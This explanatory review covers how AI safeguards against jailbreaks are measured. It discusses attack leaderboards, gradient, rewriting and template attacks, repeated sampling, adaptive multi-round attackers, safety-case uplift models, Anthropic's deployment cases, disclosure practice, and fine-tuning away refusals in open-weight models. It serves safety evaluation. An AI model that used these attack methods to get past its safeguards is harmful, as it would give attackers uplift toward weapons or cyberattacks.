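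The announcement's claim that costs varied by more than a hundredfold compares an average with a bound calculated by a different method. For an attacker who screens combinations and stops at the first confirmed jailbreak, Timm and colleagues estimate a cost of $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain and excluding biology. The bound is 69 to 139 times the Grok figures and 24 to 46 times the Gemini figures. The gap is still large, and the models ranked the same under every setting they tried.

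### How grading affects the leaderboard

Three automated graders scored each answer for compliance, relevance and the share of expected harmful details it contained. An answer counted as harmful only if it passed all three checks. People labelled 600 answers, and the graders' combined verdict matched 89% of those labels. The graders flagged 2.3% of harmless answers and missed 23.6% of harmful ones. These rates slightly understate the graders' errors, because the researchers rechecked a label only when it disagreed with the graders. Before the recheck, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

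With so many missed answers, the 75% threshold is stricter than it looks. By the correction for grader error described earlier, an observed rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of

(0.75 − 0.023) / (1 − 0.023 − 0.236) ≈ 98%

A combination that actually worked on 90% of requests would usually score below the threshold. In biology, the graders missed a third of harmful answers, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average. They must miss fewer harmful answers from the most effective jailbreaks, because ten of the expert's combinations passed the biology threshold on an older model, Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 is only weak evidence that its biology safeguards are robust.

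The same problem affects the two models with no universal jailbreaks. The labelled sample included 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models, none of them harmful. It therefore shows that the graders rarely flag these models' harmless answers, but not how often they would miss a harmful one.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI also uses these techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination reliably produces usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that other companies already use. A developer whose model fails has therefore not kept up with its competitors, but a model that meets the standard isn't necessarily secure.

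The leaderboard by Timm and colleagues excludes dynamic methods, which repeatedly change an attack according to the target's responses, because running such a search for every model and request would cost too much. They acknowledge that these methods can work especially well against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. One excluded method, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, had already defeated Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The leaderboard is therefore useful for identifying weak safeguards, but it doesn't measure how well the strongest ones withstand an attacker who adapts.

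### Counting computation

Two attacks with the same number of attempts can require very different amounts of computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures effort as the number of arithmetic operations an attack needs. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL operations, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 3.5 trillion operations to process 250 tokens. The total also includes the operations used to compute gradients and to run the grader and any model that helps write the attack.

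They plotted the share of successful attacks against the average computation spent so far. One summary of this curve is the amount of computation at which half the attacks have succeeded. They compared three attacks, each limited to ten steps. The gradient attack needs access to the model's weights. The rewriting attack has another model revise the request after each failure, and the template attack tries known ways of disguising the request at random.

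The table compares the open-weight model Qwen3-4B with a version that had additional safety training. Computation is in trillions of operations.

| Attack | Success, original | Success, safety-trained | Computation for 50% success, original | Computation for 50% success, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 36% | 67% | Not reached | 189 |
| Rewriting | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
| Template | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

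Safety training made the rewriting attack less successful and increased the resources it needed, but it made the gradient attack much more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks in ordinary language, while the gradient attack finds unusual strings of tokens. A developer who tested with only one of these attacks could misjudge the training.

Measuring an attack by the computation it needs can also make a model look more robust than it is. To reach 50% success, the gradient attack needed 20 times as much computation on the Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as on the one with 0.5 billion, and the template attack needed 2.8 times as much. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from running a larger model, because the gradient attack runs the model about 130 times per step and the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters. Ehghaghi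 and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of computation. The gradient attack's success rate after ten steps is better evidence of robustness, and it fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one.

The study covers only open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and no separate safeguards. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't adapt their attacks to any defence. Using the approach with adaptive attacks on a complete system would be more informative.

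### Repeated attempts and rare failures

The easiest way for an attacker to use a larger budget is to try again. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

A test can easily miss a rare failure. By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 1,000 independent trials can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the tester would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

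Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much repeating a request matters in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. They first recorded the answer each model gives when it always picks the most probable token, then sampled 10,000 answers per request.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable tokens | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
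|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were equally safe in the first test, but not in the second. Testing only one answer per request therefore can't reliably show which of two models is safer against a persistent attacker.

With so many answers per request, some of the flagged answers may be false alarms. Olmo's low figure shows that false alarms were rare on that model's answers, at most about one in 50,000 if spread evenly, but the grader may have made more mistakes on the other models' answers.

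### Estimating a rare probability with fewer samples

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They steer the model's activations away from refusal, which makes harmful answers more common, and then correct for the change. If q(y) is the probability of answer y from the steered model and p(y) its probability from the original, the estimate from k answers is

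harm probability ≈ (1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] × h(yᵢ)

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the steered model gives one 10% of the time. If each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the steered model, the tester gives it a weight of 0.001. About 50 of 500 steered answers will be harmful, so the estimated rate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

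In the tests, the method gave about the same estimates as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the weights, so it suits developers better than outside testers. The grader's mistakes also carry over into the estimates, and the method works well only if the steered model produces the same kinds of harmful answers as the original.

The estimates also varied greatly with wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For one request to Phi-4, the probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. An attacker who varies the wording can therefore do far better than one who repeats the same request, and a very low probability for one wording provides little reassurance.

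### Forecasting failures that a test hasn't seen

A deployed model receives many more requests than any test includes, so even small probabilities of a harmful answer add up. Much of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, which a small test may miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these probabilities from a smaller set of requests. They found that for the most dangerous requests, −log p, where p is the probability of a harmful answer, tends to fall by a constant proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. They fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

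The table shows an invented example. The first two rows represent measurements, in which −ln p falls by a quarter, and the other two extrapolate that trend.

| Number of requests | −ln p for the most dangerous request | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of all forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted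 a standard curve to all the probabilities, had an average error of a factor of about 250, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because that takes little compute. In a smaller test with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any request would reach a 50% probability of harm.

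The method assumes that future requests will resemble the ones in the test, so it can forecast what happens when many people use the same kinds of requests, but not when someone invents a new jailbreak. Angell and colleagues also got accurate forecasts, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the risk from the other 70%. But they split the requests at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be in deployment.

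### Attacks over several rounds

Some benchmarks now include an attacker that adapts. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) tests AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attacker is a language model that reads the defending model's responses and can change its approach over 15 rounds. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds.

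When Jain and colleagues counted only the first round, 0% to 1% of attacks succeeded. Over all 15 rounds, the rate was 8.3% to 19.0%, depending on the defending model. The increase could come from the extra attempts as well as from adapting. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed 14% of the time, even without adaptation. To separate the two effects, a tester can compare the adaptive attacker with one that makes 15 fresh attempts without seeing the responses.

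The lack of memory also limits what the results show about chatbots. It's a reasonable assumption when an attacker starts a new conversation for each attempt. In a single long conversation, though, a safeguard could use the earlier attempts as a warning, but the attacker could also build on the model's previous answers.

Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone, so a test with a single attacking model can miss more than half of what a varied group would find. The defending models also had different weaknesses. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded in 60% of runs against Claude and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Developers whose application resembles that scenario would choose the wrong model if they looked only at the overall rates.

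## Deciding from test results whether to deploy

Suppose testers report that a skilled person needs about 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak for a model. Whether the developer can safely release the model also depends on who would misuse it, how many attempts they would make, how much its answers would help them, and how fast the developer would find and fix a weakness.

Only the harmful help a model gives beyond what existing tools provide should count in a deployment decision. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) call this harmful capability uplift in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. A jailbreak that produces an answer found in a school textbook gives no uplift, however reliably it works.

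The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) divides the decision into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders gather or assess some of it.
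4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement, and show that justification to others for criticism.

Writing the requirement first makes it harder for a developer to pick a standard that its model has already met. But the steps don't settle how much robustness is enough.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

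A safety case is one way to decide whether test results justify deployment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. In the simplest kind, the developer argues that the model is incapable of causing the harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer has to argue that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

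Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument for a hypothetical developer. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The argument starts with tests:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what this person would need to ask.
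2. Red-teamers try to get answers. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unprotected model's answer.
3. For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests answered against time spent.
4. The developer adds time for safeguards tested separately. For example, the system tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds the time that another team needed to get a new account.
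5. The combined curves give E(r), the time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards.

A second model converts this time into expected harm per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep trying, and p(t) is the probability of success after time t. Experts estimate p(t) for a world without the assistant (p_none) and for one with an unprotected assistant (p_pre). The safeguards delay the attacker:

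p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests per week, so r requests take r/Q weeks. With the protected assistant, the attacker needs E(r) more weeks to reach the same probability of success. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant. The developer releases the model only if the estimated risk is below a threshold.

### An illustrative calculation

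All the numbers in this example are invented. Each year, 100 people attempt an attack. Ninety give up after 4 weeks and ten continue for 30 weeks. Each week of work adds 0.01 percentage points to the probability of success without the assistant and 0.1 points with an unprotected version of it. A successful attack does $100 million in damage.

The attackers work for 90 × 4 + 10 × 30 = 660 weeks in total. That gives 0.066 expected successes a year without the assistant and 0.66 with an unprotected one, so the unprotected assistant adds $59.4 million a year in expected damage.

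Now suppose that getting past the safeguards takes 10 weeks, after which the assistant answers everything. The ten persistent attackers have 20 useful weeks left and achieve 10 × 20 × 0.001 = 0.2 expected successes. The other 90 give up too early. The formula, taken literally, gives them no chance of success because they spend all their time on the jailbreak. A more cautious assumption is that they fall back on other tools, which adds 0.036. The total is 0.236 expected successes, and the uplift is $17.0 million.

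| Change to one assumption | Uplift per year |
|---|---|
| None | $17.0 million |
| Getting past the safeguards takes 5 weeks | $22.0 million |
| Getting past the safeguards takes 2 weeks | $39.4 million |
| The assistant helps twice as much per week | $37.0 million |
| A public jailbreak works immediately | $59.4 million |
| Ten times as many attempts | $170.0 million |

The number of attempts affects the estimated uplift most, because uplift is proportional to it and an estimate of it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Red teaming cannot narrow that range, but it does measure the delay. Halving the delay from 10 weeks to 5 changes the uplift little, but at 2 weeks the 90 less patient attackers also succeed.

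The relative benefit of the safeguards is easier to defend. In the example, they remove 71% of the uplift regardless of the number of attempts or the damage per success. Clymer and colleagues call their own version a toy model with very uncertain parameters, but they think it is generally more helpful than no model.

Clymer and colleagues also simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer who responded within one month would be in time. That is soon enough only because their simulated attacker needs weeks or months. A one-month response would be far too slow for an attack like GPT-6.2 Astra's break-ins on Zero Energy, which typically took less than a day. They leave such fast threats as an open question.

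### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Anthropic's policy requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 was that capable when it released the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it applied the protections as a precaution because it could not rule out that capability.

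Unlike Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic declined to estimate the expected harm. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says this is because no solid real-world statistics exist for this risk. Anthropic instead aimed to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It was most concerned about an attacker who uses a publicly known universal jailbreak to get dozens of answers over weeks or months.

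The main evidence on how much effort a jailbreak takes came from the public demo of February 2025. The four people who got answers to all eight questions needed at least an estimated 33 hours each, and 50 on average. However, they attacked an earlier system with larger classifiers, and the questions were about chemical weapons, while the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic partly addressed this gap by replaying successful attacks from its bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report jailbreaks. The release version blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. Because the attacks were fixed, this test shows little about attackers who adapt to the new classifiers.

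Anthropic also measured how fast it could respond to jailbreaks. It had a model write variations on known jailbreaks and trained a classifier on them, which reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that more fundamental weaknesses could take weeks or months to fix.

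From this evidence, Anthropic predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on one day in five to ten, or less often, but it published no calculation for this figure. At one day in ten, they would be available about 36 days a year. If those days were scattered, the gaps would hinder an attacker who needs steady advice. The protection would be much weaker if the days came in a single stretch or if the attacker saved up questions. Anthropic acknowledged that someone might get a useful plan in a short time, but provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis. The evidence supports its claim that misuse had become much harder, but doesn't show how much risk remained.

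### Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, after US and UK government testers and outside organisations had spent thousands of hours red teaming it. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Quartz (2026). Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower weakness that let them get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one.

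On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and on Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its tests showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken model, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit, which suggests that the jailbreak gave very little uplift. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary programming requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access resumed the next day (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

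Red teamers had looked mainly for universal jailbreaks, but the government acted on a narrow one. Nobody had agreed beforehand which findings would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. A jailbreak's rating depends on how much capability it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds no capability gets the lowest rating regardless of the other three factors.

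This makes the choice of baseline very important. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. The finding would have been severe then but rates zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks this way is sensible for deciding which report to handle first, but it can hide a growing risk. If several poorly protected models offer the same help, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little by this measure, even though attackers can do more than before. Anthropic's 2025 report avoided this problem by using the tools available in 2023 as its baseline.

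By November 2026, Anthropic was choosing safeguards for each group of users. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two forms of access. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos 5.2. The safety of Mythos 5.2 access depends on how well Anthropic vets applicants and whether attackers can steal an approved customer's credentials.

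### Why results expire

A test result applies to one version of a system, and any change to that system can make the result obsolete. A new model may follow jailbreaks that were too complicated for its predecessor, and a new policy changes what the classifiers should block. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology blocks in August 2026. Earlier tests of those blocks therefore no longer describe the product. Even without a change, a classifier tested in English may miss the same request in another language.

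Other changes happen outside the developer's control. The AI Security Institute warns that new agent frameworks, which let a model use tools and work through long tasks, may allow users to get more out of a model than testers did. People also keep inventing new attacks. Old attacks can remain useful after their test results are out of date, so developers should rerun them on every new model.

Anthropic committed in 2025 to reassess its safeguards at least once a year. It also reviews them before it releases a significantly different model, puts an existing model into a new kind of product, or offers a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Between reviews, it runs classifiers on past conversations. These can be larger and slower than those that check answers live, because no user is waiting. Outside firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and the bug bounty pays up to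 $26,000 for a universal one. Monitoring can still miss a jailbreak that also evades the offline classifiers, so a period with no detected jailbreaks is only weak evidence that nobody has found one.

### Reporting jailbreaks to developers

Outsiders find many weaknesses, but they often have no good way to report them. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, describe this case and propose four changes for developers:

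- Confidentiality agreements should let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a waiting period, and notify governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish the criteria they use to grade severity, ideally with an independent appeal.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm.
- Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

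In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long fixes take. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988.

Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so the authors have a professional interest in this system. But their case for sharing jailbreaks is strong, because the same jailbreak can work on several companies' models, and current agreements may prevent its finder from telling the other companies. Google objects that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic's measurements suggest that some attacks do require this, while others need only a retrained classifier. Anthropic already accepts reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5 without a confidentiality agreement, though it doesn't pay for them. Its programme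 for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is more restrictive.

### When anyone can download the weights

FAR.AI ran its May 2026 test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, *Security Stress Test*, through the developer's official API. The three kinds of attack that broke the model's safeguards needed different amounts of access and time:

| Access the attacker needs | Attacker's time | Success |
|---|---|---|
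| User's message only | 15 minutes | 100% |
| User's message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Both, plus the start of the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

These results show that the hosted service had weak safeguards. They don't measure the effect of publishing the weights, because the testers never ran the model themselves. DeepSeek could add classifiers to its API or stop customers from writing the start of an answer.

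Neither change would affect a copy on someone else's computer. Whoever runs the model can leave out every external safeguard and fine-tune away its refusals. *Illusory Safety* (2025) reports that such fine-tuning worked on a DeepSeek model and on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Those three companies can monitor or close their fine-tuning services. The developer of a downloaded model has no such control and, as *Security Stress Test* points out, cannot patch copies already in use.

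A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume that external safeguards add no delay. In the illustrative calculation, the relevant uplift is $59.4 million, even if the hosted version's is $17.0 million. Publishing is also harder to reverse, because the developer cannot restrict access when a test reveals a new danger. Inference-time methods can still help an honest company that runs the model for its own customers. To limit deliberate misuse, the developer must keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights, for instance by filtering the training data. Clymer and colleagues note that filtering may not work well, since much of that knowledge also has legitimate uses, and that current methods for removing knowledge after training are fragile.
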